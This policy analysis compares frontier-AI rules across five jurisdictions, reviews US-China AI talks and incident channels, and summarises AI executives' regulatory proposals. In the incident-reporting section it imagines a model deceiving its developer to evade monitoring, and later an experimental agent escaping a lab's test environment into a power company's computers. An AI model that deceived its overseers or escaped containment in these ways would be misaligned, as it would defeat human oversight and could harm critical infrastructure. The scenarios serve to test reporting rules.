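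The table also has no row for the United States as a country, and every binding American duty in it comes from a state. GCSP counts the Great American AI Act as evidence because it aims at a comparable threshold, but the Act is only a discussion draft in Congress that reflects what two representatives want.

### The dangers that the rules name

Californian legislators justified SB 53 by pointing to "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). These are three of the think tank's four dangers, and the fourth, mass manipulation, is missing.

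European law defines systemic risk much more broadly, as significant effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). All four dangers fit that definition, and the EU's voluntary code of practice lists them by name, including manipulation. South Korea's law refers to life, physical safety and fundamental rights but doesn't name any of the four.

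China's position has changed the most. A standards committee once dropped AI-assisted weapons from a draft, but Framework 2.0 covers them at length. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the framework's drafters feared extremists could use AI systems to learn about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and advised developers to keep such material out of their training data. The drafters also put human control at the top of a list of principles for trustworthy AI and proposed "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap" (China Daily, 2025).

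Weapons and loss of control are the most clearly shared dangers, because both Californian legislators and Chinese standards experts named them. Manipulation is the least clearly shared, and governments also have the most reason to disagree about it, because what one calls manipulation another may call political speech. The Strategic Foresight Group seems to have recognized this difficulty. Its report describes four dangers, but the launch notice says the compact's minimum safeguards would aim to prevent only two: AI that enables weapons of mass destruction, and irreversible loss of human control.

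### Two models in five jurisdictions

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common estimate is six times the number of the model's parameters (its adjustable values) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens needs 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³), or about 5 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). A model with a trillion parameters and 50 trillion tokens needs 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

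In this hypothetical example, two separate companies, each with annual revenue above $500 million, release these models, A and B, to the public in all five jurisdictions in December 2026.

In the EU, A is five times over the threshold and B thirty times, so both companies have all the duties for systemic risk. They must also write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. These basic duties begin at a far lower threshold, which the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* sets at 10²³ FLOP for a model that can generate language.

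In California, SB 53 does not apply to A, which reaches only half the threshold. B's developer must publish a framework and a report on the model, and report critical incidents to the state. If that company had revenue of only $100 million, it would still have to report incidents but not publish a framework, because the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* distinguishes between a "frontier developer" and a "large frontier developer". New York requires nothing for either model until 1 January 2027. After that, B's developer will have much the same duties there, but less time to report an incident.

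South Korea doesn't regulate A either, at least under its rules for frontier models. B meets the compute threshold, but the rules cover it only if it also meets two other tests. By late 2026 its developer might argue that rivals have overtaken B and it is no longer state of the art. If that argument fails, the company must run a risk management programme over the model's whole life. According to Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a team independent of the people who develop and market the model must carry out assessments, which the company updates every quarter, and the company must give the science ministry documents within three months.

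Neither figure matters in China. LexisNexis' *Update to China's AI framework* describes a rule that developers of large models must file a record with the authorities before offering products to the public. The rule depends on whether the service is public, so both companies would have to file. Framework 2.0's advice about weapons and human control would apply equally to both models, but it isn't binding.

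A has frontier-safety duties in one of five jurisdictions, while B has them in the EU and California, probably in South Korea, and in New York from January.

In a third, harder case, a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a customer adds 2 × 10²⁵ by training it further, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶, just over the Korean threshold. The ministry's draft notice on how companies should meet the safety duty counts all training-related computation, including fine-tuning, unless it made no real difference to performance. A company whose changes are substantial enough to bring a model over the threshold takes on every duty. In its comments on the draft, *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026), the software trade association BSA objects that the customer would have to assess risks from training it had no part in, while the original developer, which knows most about the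 model, would have no duties. BSA, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, has an interest in lighter rules, but it has identified a real gap in the draft.

### What a tenfold gap does to a common threshold

The European Commission's *Article 51* reproduces the AI Act as of 27 July 2026, after that year's amendments, and a model above 10²⁵ FLOP is still presumed to have "high impact capabilities". The Strategic Foresight Group's band runs from ten to a hundred times that amount. GCSP mentions the AI Act when it discusses testing but not when it discusses thresholds, where the Act would have been the most obvious counterexample.

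Its claim about China is also poorly supported. GCSP writes that the TC260 framework has a special tier for advanced systems "near the same marker" of 10²⁶ FLOP, but neither SESEC nor Sheehan and Singer give a FLOP figure. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* describes five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious, based on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. The first version of the framework did propose that developers register systems whose computing and reasoning capacity passed "a certain threshold", but LexisNexis reports no number for that either. Chinese officials may still choose one. TC260 published a draft standard on grading AI applications in July 2026, and the public can comment on it until September 2027, according to China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification*.

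California, New York and South Korea all set the threshold at 10²⁶, but they did not choose it independently. Biden's executive order had already used the figure, and New York adopted California's definition of a frontier model. GCSP describes the pieces as "emerging independently" in different capitals, which is plainly wrong in New York's case. Copying is weaker evidence of a shared view of danger than independent agreement would be.

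The thresholds also have different legal effects, so the EU, South Korea and California would not regulate the same models even if they all set the same number. In the EU, passing the threshold is normally enough to trigger the duties, and the Commission can also designate a model that falls below it. In South Korea, a model that passes the threshold must also meet two further conditions. In California, passing the threshold makes a developer subject to the law, but the company's revenue determines how much of the law applies.

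Every model above 10²⁶ FLOP is also above 10²⁵, so the EU already regulates every model that a common threshold of 10²⁶ would cover. The four laws therefore do agree on models like B. The compact could still take 10²⁶ as a floor, and the EU could go on regulating smaller models as well.

Having different training-compute thresholds works as long as nobody tries to align them. If governments do, the effect depends on who moves. South Korea and the two American states could lower theirs to 10²⁵, which would make the rules stricter on average. Or the EU could raise its threshold to 10²⁶, which would free model A, which falls between the two thresholds, from the only frontier-safety duties it has. Nearly all the pressure is for a higher threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted one to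 ease the burden on their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who is better known for warning about AI risk, also supported a revision.

They have a point, because the EU's figure dates from 2023. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, by April 2026, tens of models were about to pass it and the Commission had not committed to updating it. If nobody changes it, a threshold meant for exceptional models will eventually cover ordinary ones. Still, if the EU moved to 10²⁶, the thresholds in the four laws would match only because the EU had loosened its rules.

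### Is compute a good guide to danger?

Any compute threshold assumes that more computation means more danger. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) argues that better training methods are weakening this link, because laboratories have built sophisticated models with less compute than earlier models needed. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the view that the Chinese company DeepSeek has shown that frontier capabilities are possible with less compute.

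If, for illustration, better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, a model that once took 10²⁶ FLOP to train would take 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years. A few weeks later, it would fall below even the European threshold of 10²⁵. The model would be just as dangerous, and the world might be no better at defending itself.

A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, but nobody knows what the model can do until somebody has tested it. Defenders of compute thresholds don't usually claim that compute measures danger, but regulators need an inexpensive way to decide which models are worth testing, and compute use is hard to keep out of a developer's own accounts. The Strategic Foresight Group would combine its compute band with evidence of capabilities well beyond those of earlier models, and would revise the number as algorithms improve.

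Compute thresholds can miss dangerous models, and how much this matters depends on what a government can do about a model below the threshold. The European Commission can designate such a model as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its number of users, its autonomy and the tools it can use. The Commission must also update the threshold when technology requires. South Korea's extra conditions can only exempt models from its law, and California's SB 53 has no power of designation. If a developer used 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to build a model that could advise on biological weapons, SB 53 would not require a framework or an incident report, even if the developer's own staff were worried about the model. The problem is manageable for the EU but serious for the other three laws. A compact built around a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have the same weakness unless it included a power to designate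 models like the EU's.

### Testing and reporting under the same names

Testing before release is closer to the weakest point of agreement in the legal texts, although GCSP calls it the strongest. Only the EU requires developers to evaluate and adversarially test every model above its threshold. South Korea requires a process for finding risks that draws on adversarial testing, research and past incidents. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it assesses catastrophic risk and then do what it described, so a company with a more thorough framework takes on more obligations. This could still lead to better testing if publicity shames companies into it.

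Incident reporting has better support because all four laws require it, though their deadlines differ. GCSP proposes a 72-hour deadline, the same as New York's. California allows 15 days, except when somebody is in imminent danger. South Korea requires a first report within 24 hours, an account of the initial response within seven days, and an account of the outcome within 15 days.

BSA has asked the Korean ministry for more time to report incidents, partly because it says the EU and California allow more. Its comparison with the EU is mistaken because it relies on Article 73 of the AI Act, which covers high-risk AI systems. That article allows 15 days for most serious incidents, ten after a death and two for the most severe disruptions. For general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act requires a report "without undue delay" and sets no number of days, so the time allowed might be shorter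 or longer than 15 days.

Deadlines would be fairly easy to align. It would be harder to agree on what has to be reported, as two invented incidents show.

In the first case, model B deceives its developer to avoid monitoring, and an engineer notices before any harm occurs. California requires a report if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. In the EU, a "serious incident" involves death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. None of these has happened, so the developer may have nothing to report. It is unclear whether Korea would require a report, because Eichen lists loss of control as an example of a safety incident, but the draft notice refers to a risk that has actually materialised.

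In the second, a fault in model B makes services built on it turn away applicants from one ethnic group. This could well be a serious incident in the EU, because it breaches anti-discrimination law, and perhaps in South Korea, whose constitution guarantees equality. It isn't one in California, because it caused no deaths or loss of control.

According to ICT4Peace Foundation, Sundeep Waslekar, president of the Strategic Foresight Group, has proposed a shared register of incidents. Such a register would collect different events from different countries. For example, GCSP proposes making any unauthorised copying of model weights (the files that contain a trained model) reportable, but by BSA's account of SB 53, California counts a theft only once it has led to injury or damage.

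### Different aims behind similar words

Chinese and Western texts may resemble each other while serving different purposes. Sheehan and Singer write that control over politically sensitive content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules so far, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary reasons, and they don't expect that to change. Framework 2.0 covers nearly thirty risks, including weapons, loss of control and "information content risks", but of these three, only the last has led to law.

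Although the framework has an official English translation and its drafters presented the first version as part of China's global diplomacy on AI, Sheehan and Singer conclude that it is mainly for domestic use. This suggests that the passages on catastrophe are not there just for foreign readers. TC260 released the framework during a Chinese cybersecurity week rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later, and the first version led within four months to a draft plan for technical standards. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, are already in effect.

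Safeguards in different countries can reduce the same danger even when the motives behind them differ. If a Chinese laboratory removes instructions for nerve agents from its training data because the Chinese Communist Party fears unrest, and an American laboratory does so because it fears a lawsuit, terrorists lose two sources of help. This argument for convergence is persuasive for weapons and, to a lesser extent, for loss of control, since the Party has its own reasons to want AI systems that obey. It fails for manipulation, because the Chinese state's idea of harmful persuasion includes criticism that other governments protect.

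Motives matter when resources are short, because a developer with a small safety team will work first on whatever the regulator checks before launch, which in China has been content. Sheehan and Singer thought in 2025 that China would turn its framework into binding standards much faster than the United States usually does. That may still happen, but more than a year later the standard on grading AI applications is a draft with a long consultation ahead.

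### Countries with other priorities

Most of the world's governments have written none of these rules, and many would start with different dangers. At the February conference that Tewari and Hickok describe, participants from the Global South in particular argued that safety is first about harms that are already happening, such as biased outputs, misinformation and discriminatory systems. Some worried that too much attention to frontier risks would hide this damage. Small island states were still building basic infrastructure, and many countries in their region had no data protection framework. One participant spoke of a "tyranny of small differences", in which people agree on goals such as preventing harm but can't agree on which harm to prevent first.

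The Strategic Foresight Group argues that a compact limited to extreme risks would leave countries free to deal with everything else as they like. It would also give importing countries a role through what the group calls demand-side governance. A government that builds no frontier models can still set conditions for the ones it lets in, using certification, insurance requirements or its own purchasing. If enough large markets did this together, developers would have to meet their terms wherever the models came from.

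The second answer is more interesting because it doesn't depend on the United States or China agreeing to anything. Product standards spread through strict markets in the same way. But there is no guarantee how governments would use this leverage. If Brazil or South Africa could set terms for American and Chinese developers, their ministers might reasonably use that power to seek cheaper access, support for local languages or protection against biased lending, and leave others to address the risks from pathogens.

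## How far can the United States and China agree on AI risk?

American and Chinese companies build most of the world's frontier models, so an agreement on extreme risks would leave much of the danger unaddressed if either government did not join. The two governments first held official talks on AI in 2024. By late November 2026 they had agreed to set up a dialogue and a channel for warning each other about incidents, but had not published any shared rule that AI companies must follow.

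### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The first talks took place in Geneva in May 2024 and made no progress. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame the choice of delegates. The United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials. The discussion drifted from AI risks towards politics and trade.

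This may have cause and effect backwards. Governments choose delegates to suit what they want to discuss, and if Beijing mainly wanted to complain about American trade restrictions, Chinese engineers with the same instructions would have complained too. Accounts of the agenda also differ. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the meeting focused on military uses of AI. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) that it covered technological risks, global governance and other matters of mutual concern.

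In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping each declared that humans, not AI, must decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. Neither made this conditional on the other doing the same. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, each side had already decided on the policy for its own reasons, so the two negotiated when and where to announce it.

Official talks resumed only in 2026, after Anthropic announced in April that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software and that the company would not release the model to the public. When Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models".

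Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own list of results. The seventh item on the Chinese list, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), establishes a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports nearly the same terms in the White House fact sheet. But the White House promised the next meeting "by" November and said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese list calls it AI.

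The phrase "next exchange" implies an earlier one. Negotiators from both countries had discussed AI during trade consultations just before the visit, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), and China's commerce ministry counted these discussions as the first AI dialogue.

It is unclear whether a second session has taken place. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported on 11 November that Bessent expected a dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi were about to meet at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The Chinese account of their meeting on 19 November, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention a session of the AI dialogue. On 24 November, the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the session as scheduled for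 that month, in a photo caption to Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026).

Bessent did claim one new result from Shenzhen. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved when their armed forces use AI. It is unclear how much this covers, because in the same interview Bessent applied it to "any military decisions", to "major military actions" and to the launch of a "major military operation". For example, a drone that picks its own target is making a military decision but not launching a major operation.

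The Chinese account doesn't record any such agreement. In it, Xi makes the much more general point that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and make sure that AI always remains under human control. The military understanding is wider than the 2024 nuclear one, which both presidents affirmed, but it has weaker support until Beijing confirms Bessent's version. Trump also told the Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported.

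### The incident channel

The incident channel is the most concrete result so far, and some have compared it to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. When the governments announced it, Berkowitz noted that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not cover who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

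Chinese officials seem to know that these details are missing. Someone involved in the Chinese negotiations told the Chinese state-media account 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to move on to specifics in November. Yuyuan Tantian proposed that they first define a major risk and a serious loss of control, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should follow if one side fails to report. The last item would be a big step, since a penalty for not reporting would turn a voluntary exchange into something like an obligation.

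Each government can also pass on only what it knows. The United States has no federal law that requires frontier developers to report incidents, so federal officials would depend on reports made to California or on companies choosing to tell them. China's framework on AI risks is only guidance and sets no binding deadline. California state senator Jerry McNerney suggested to Yuyuan Tantian that California could go first, building trust and institutions while federal cooperation moves slowly. His suggestion is more plausible because California already collects incident reports.

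The channel could help if, for example, an experimental AI agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory's test environment and got into the computers of an American power company. American analysts would see an intrusion from China. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua warns that governments may mistake system failures like this for hostile intent, and that the uncertainty could itself destabilise a crisis.

A Chinese warning would help, though a government that had launched a deliberate attack could say the same thing. Technical detail makes a warning credible. If the laboratory says which software weakness the agent used and how to shut it down, the power company can check this against its own records within hours, even if it distrusts the Chinese government.

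To be believed, the sender has to admit that a laboratory lost control of a model, show roughly how capable the model is, and perhaps reveal a software weakness that its own spies were using. Governments will therefore be tempted to wait, and to report mainly what the other side is about to discover anyway. Such reports would still be useful in a crisis, but they would be a poor way to learn about near misses.

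### What rivals can share

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argue for keeping the talks modest. They note that both governments want to reduce certain dangers at home whatever the other does, so officials can compare methods without bargaining over concessions. Each country would test its models and add safeguards because it thinks this wise, and would tell the other how. They call this approach "parallel", a word they borrow from Matt Sheehan, whose work on China's framework appeared earlier.

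MacCarthy and Schonander propose talks on only three topics: AI that enables cyberattacks, AI that makes biological, chemical or nuclear weapons easier to build or use, and unreliable AI that could do catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure. Technical experts from government agencies would meet regularly to compare ways of testing for these dangers before release and reducing them afterwards. MacCarthy and Schonander do not want a treaty or even shared norms. Red lines and limits on releasing models might come later, once the two sides trust each other more.

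Others want more from the talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, hopes for safety agreements that would put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. The industry analyst Paul Triolo suggests a crisis mechanism with red lines in areas such as AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander thought in July that both proposals went too far for the next phase.

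Two months later the governments agreed on an incident channel, which falls between the two positions. It is part of what Triolo had in mind, but it came without red lines. MacCarthy and Schonander wanted experts to lead a technical exchange, well away from disputes over technology exports. Instead, the Treasury Secretary leads for the United States, and the September discussion took place during trade consultations. This gives the dialogue political weight, but it also makes it easy for either side to bargain with safety or to cancel the talks in a quarrel about tariffs.

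Rivals can share test methods because the receiver can check their value without trusting the sender. If American experts explain how they test whether a model would help someone grow a dangerous virus, Chinese engineers can run a similar test on their own models and see whether it finds anything. The United States benefits too, because a pathogen that a terrorist makes with a Chinese model can spread there. Both sides would still withhold full sets of test questions about viruses, which could help someone make a weapon, and detailed results, which would reveal what their best models can do.

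Some items on the list are less harmless than they look. MacCarthy and Schonander include alignment, in the sense of making models do what their users intend, and methods of protecting AI systems from attack. A model that follows instructions better is also a better product and a better military tool. Protecting a Chinese system from criminals also makes it harder for American intelligence agencies to break into. Officials could reasonably share ways to stop a model from helping with nerve agents while refusing to share the rest.

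### What they keep to themselves

MacCarthy and Schonander would leave three subjects off the agenda: advanced chips, China's access to American models, and its policy on open models, which anybody can download and modify.

Chips are general-purpose, so any that the United States sold to China to make models safer would also add to the Chinese capabilities it wants to limit. McGuire favours tighter export controls but thinks the two countries can still cooperate on safety, as long as their talks don't cover the controls.

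Access to models is harder to separate from safety. The companies and agencies that defend Chinese hospitals and banks could use Mythos to find weaknesses before criminals do, but attackers could use it to find them too. Anthropic's defensive programme, Project Glasswing, has grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned down a Chinese think tank's request for access. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to both Mythos and a safeguarded version, Claude Fable 5. By mid-July it had lifted the order for Fable 5 but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. Triolo calls Chinese access "politically radioactive" in Washington.

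The weakest part of MacCarthy and Schonander's plan is that it excludes open models. Bessent's stated aim in May was to keep advanced models away from non-state actors, but once a developer posts a capable model for download, a terrorist group can obtain it and try to remove its safeguards, and no agreement between governments can recall it. Yet almost all Chinese models are open, and Beijing would see pressure to change this as an attempt to hold back its industry. The US government also encourages open models, so it could hardly ask China to stop releasing them.

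MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that the two countries work together on safeguards for open models, which they describe as an unsolved technical problem. Solving it would largely remove the conflict. Until then, talks that exclude the question of whether to release a dangerous model openly can't fully address terrorist misuse. Abiri, writing in Caixin, thinks the talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. That would let the two countries return to the question of open release without telling either to abandon open models.

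Chinese critics object to the choice of topics. Asia Times (2026) quoted the columnist Chen Xia, who predicted in July that the talks would yield "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" while Washington refused to compromise on what China truly cares about, access to technology and looser export controls. The September results came close to this prediction. MacCarthy and Schonander might answer that safety measures need no reward because they benefit the country that adopts them. This is true of testing whether AI models can help someone make bioweapons, but it gives Beijing little reason to offer measures that require it to give up more.

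### Unofficial talks

Experts from both countries kept meeting while official contacts started and stopped. In these talks, which diplomats call Track II, scholars, former officials and retired officers speak without committing their governments. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds on AI and security since October 2019 and have published three reports on terminology. Negotiators who want to define "serious loss of control" in two languages will need that work on terminology.

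In the essays by Xiao and colleagues, Xiao Qian suggests better communication about major AI incidents, joint discussions on testing, and confidence-building measures on military AI and cyber stability. Xiao wrote this before the May summit, and by September the governments had agreed to an incident channel. The experts may have made that agreement easier to reach, although alarm over Mythos would probably have moved the two governments toward it anyway.

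Sun's proposals go further on nuclear weapons. China and the United States could ask Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle of human control, then take it to the United Nations. They could also break nuclear operations into steps and agree in which ones AI is too dangerous. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so countries would have to define precisely which uses of AI "human control" permits. For example, they might let a system sort satellite images for an officer but never recommend a launch.

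These essays are evidence of what some well-connected Chinese scholars will say publicly, which may differ from government policy. Xiao asks Washington to change its mindset but asks nothing comparable of Beijing.

### Division over chips and copying

Outside the talks, the two countries have been moving apart. The United States blocked sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines to China in 2019, banned exports of Nvidia's high-end processors in 2022 and extended the machine controls in 2023. According to AsiaOne, the US Commerce Department tightened the chip rules again on 16 November 2026, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen. The new restrictions also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said China could still buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 with a licence but had ordered few because it was trying to build its own supply.

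A second dispute has arisen over copying through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. This costs far less than building a comparable model from scratch. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reported that a White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies. In July Bessent said that the administration was finding evidence of Chinese models built on American ones, and Asia Times reported that the United States might sanction the Chinese developer Moonshot AI for distilling Fable. This dispute makes access to models even harder to discuss, because every answer a model gives to a Chinese tester could become training data for a competitor.

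American allies and partners also face pressure to take sides. In November 2026 nine governments concluded an accord on AI supply chains exposed to China. Governments have good reasons to avoid relying on a rival, and securing supplies of chips or minerals doesn't prevent anybody from discussing pathogens. But trade lets each side see some of what the other is doing. American officials can use records of chip sales and cloud rentals to estimate how much computation Chinese developers use. Those estimates are likely to become less accurate as China turns to its own chips and the United States closes its data centres to Chinese customers.

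### Agreement without verification

Verification means checking that the other side keeps its promises. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a laboratory can copy, hide or retrain a trained model in private because the model is a set of files. An outsider watching a command post also can't tell whether an officer makes the decisions or merely approves what a computer suggests. Sun names verification and the lack of strategic trust among the main obstacles to deeper talks on AI and nuclear weapons.

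Whether governments need to check that a promise is being kept depends on the promise. Suppose a country that tests whether AI models can help people make bioweapons loses 2 units in money and delay, but its testing makes both countries safer by 3 units each. A country that tests alone gains 3 − 2 = 1, and if both test, each gains 3 + 3 − 2 = 4. Each country is better off testing whatever the other does, so neither government needs to check that the other is testing.

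A six-month pause in training frontier models is different. Suppose a country that pauses loses 10, and its pause makes both countries safer by 6. The table shows the gain for the United States first, then for China.

| | China pauses | China carries on |
|---|---|---|
| United States pauses | 2, 2 | −4, 6 |
| United States carries on | 6, −4 | 0, 0 |

The United States and China would both be better off if both paused AI development. But each does better by continuing, whether or not the other pauses, so without verification neither will pause, even if both fear the same catastrophe.

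MacCarthy and Schonander's plan sticks to promises that each country would keep whatever the other did, which is its great strength. The 2024 nuclear understanding is probably that kind of promise too. No leader wants a software error to start a nuclear war, and each would keep a human in charge even if the other didn't. Agreements like these can last without inspectors because each side mostly fears terrorists and its own accidents. The history of the talks offers some support for this. Two American presidents who agree on little else have both endorsed human control over military AI with Xi, though the evidence for the second endorsement is Bessent's account.

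The case against this view is that the costs of safeguards can change. If Chinese models catch up with American ones, a company could lose its lead by spending a month on testing. If the cost of testing in the example rises from 2 to 5, a country that tests alone loses 2, while each country still gains 1 if both test. Testing then has the same problem as the pause. Competition can therefore weaken safeguards that countries first adopted out of self-interest, even if neither government changes its mind about the danger.

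A government can also fear that a rival will have superior AI. If it thinks this is the worst outcome, greater alarm about AI makes it hurry. Trump said of AI in July that "whoever wins that race is probably going to win". In November Bessent described a technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

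The two countries can probably reach sincere agreements on testing for weapons risks, safeguards against terrorists and warnings about accidents. There is little reason to expect either to limit its own capabilities simply because it trusts the other to do the same. The military promise that Bessent described looks fragile for the same reason, because a side that waits for a human decision in a fast-moving battle may lose to one that doesn't.

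Honest use of the incident channel could provide a little of the missing evidence. If Chinese officials report an accident before American analysts discover it, and the details turn out to be right, the Americans have some reason to believe the next report. The same applies to American reports to China. Building such a record would take years, and officials would have to start by admitting failures they could have kept quiet.

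## Why do AI companies now ask governments for rules?

The companies that build frontier models face the same problem as the US and China, on a smaller scale. Each company fears that slowing down alone would help its rivals. Their chief executives now ask governments to step in, though they didn't always.

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable models, with safety standards and independent audits. IBM's witness there preferred rules for particular uses of AI. That July, Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned the subcommittee that within two or three years AI might let many more people carry out biological attacks. Congress passed no licensing law. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for America's lead.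 Nine months later, at the New Delhi summit, he said the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for AI, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

OpenAI therefore moved towards supporting rules, then away from it, then back. Its view of the danger may have changed over those three years, but the government in Washington and OpenAI's commercial position also changed.

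### The lunch at Evian

On 17 June 2026, the last day of the G7 summit in Evian, France, the leaders of the group of seven rich democracies had lunch with the heads of 11 technology companies. They included Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Five days earlier, Anthropic had taken its newest models offline everywhere to comply with the US government's order on foreign access. Nobody at the lunch raised this directly, according to Sky News' *AI's most powerful bosses deliver message to world leaders* (2026).

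Altman, the first of the executives to speak, told G7 leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," according to The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026). He asked for an international forum that would set accepted testing standards, publish impartial analysis of what models can do, and give governments a place to cooperate. Hassabis wanted a technical standards body, led by the United States and supported by the leading laboratories, that could revise its tests every quarter. Amodei asked the democracies to "resist the temptation to splinter" and wanted an American-led coalition to control access to the technology and isolate adversaries such as China.

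Sky News reported that Altman rejected this last idea because he wanted everyone on Earth to benefit once guardrails were in place. He also warned that real risks could become an excuse for concentrating power in a few hands. But two weeks later he proposed a US-led forum that would make AI available to nations and companies that "participate and follow the rules", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Both he and Amodei would use access as a reward, but Amodei would decide who gets it mainly by political system, and Altman by compliance.

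The leaders liked the general idea. An OpenAI official told Semafor that Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, compared the proposed forum to the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created after the financial crisis and which Carney used to chair. Emmanuel Macron made what he called a forceful plea for the United States not to keep the best AI to itself, Newsday (2026) reported. Trump called the meeting excellent. According to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026), he said of AI, "We have to be very careful with it," and added that the United States was leading China. The leaders agreed to share data and work towards common methods of assessing models, but set up no new body that day.

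Arthur Mensch, who runs the French company Mistral AI, was the sceptic among the participants. Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026) reports him saying that "owning the standards and enforcing them" would make a company unassailable outside the United States. Mistral competes with the American companies, so it would suffer if he is right.

### Three different regulators

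The executives' written proposals from the same summer are more precise than their speeches. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) matches each proposal to an existing regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American aircraft, and the industry-funded Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates American stockbrokers under federal supervision.

| | Amodei | Hassabis | Altman |
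|---|---|---|---|
| Model | FAA | FINRA | IAEA |
| Who would run it | A US federal agency | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | A US-led forum of governments and experts |
| Testing before release | Compulsory, by a qualified third party | Voluntary at first, up to 30 days before release | To standards the forum certifies |
| What happens to a company that fails | The government can block the release | Nothing at first; later, no access to the US market | Loss of access to frontier models and markets |

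These plans differ most in how soon a dangerous model could be stopped. Amodei's would let an official stop one from the first day. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes making the new body's tests a condition of sale only after the body has proved that they work. Waiting is sensible if the tests are poor, since a bad compulsory test would block harmless models and pass dangerous ones, but it is risky if a dangerous model arrives while the tests are still voluntary. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said he wanted the body running before the end of 2026. He would also let it coordinate a slowdown among the laboratories if the situation became serious enough.

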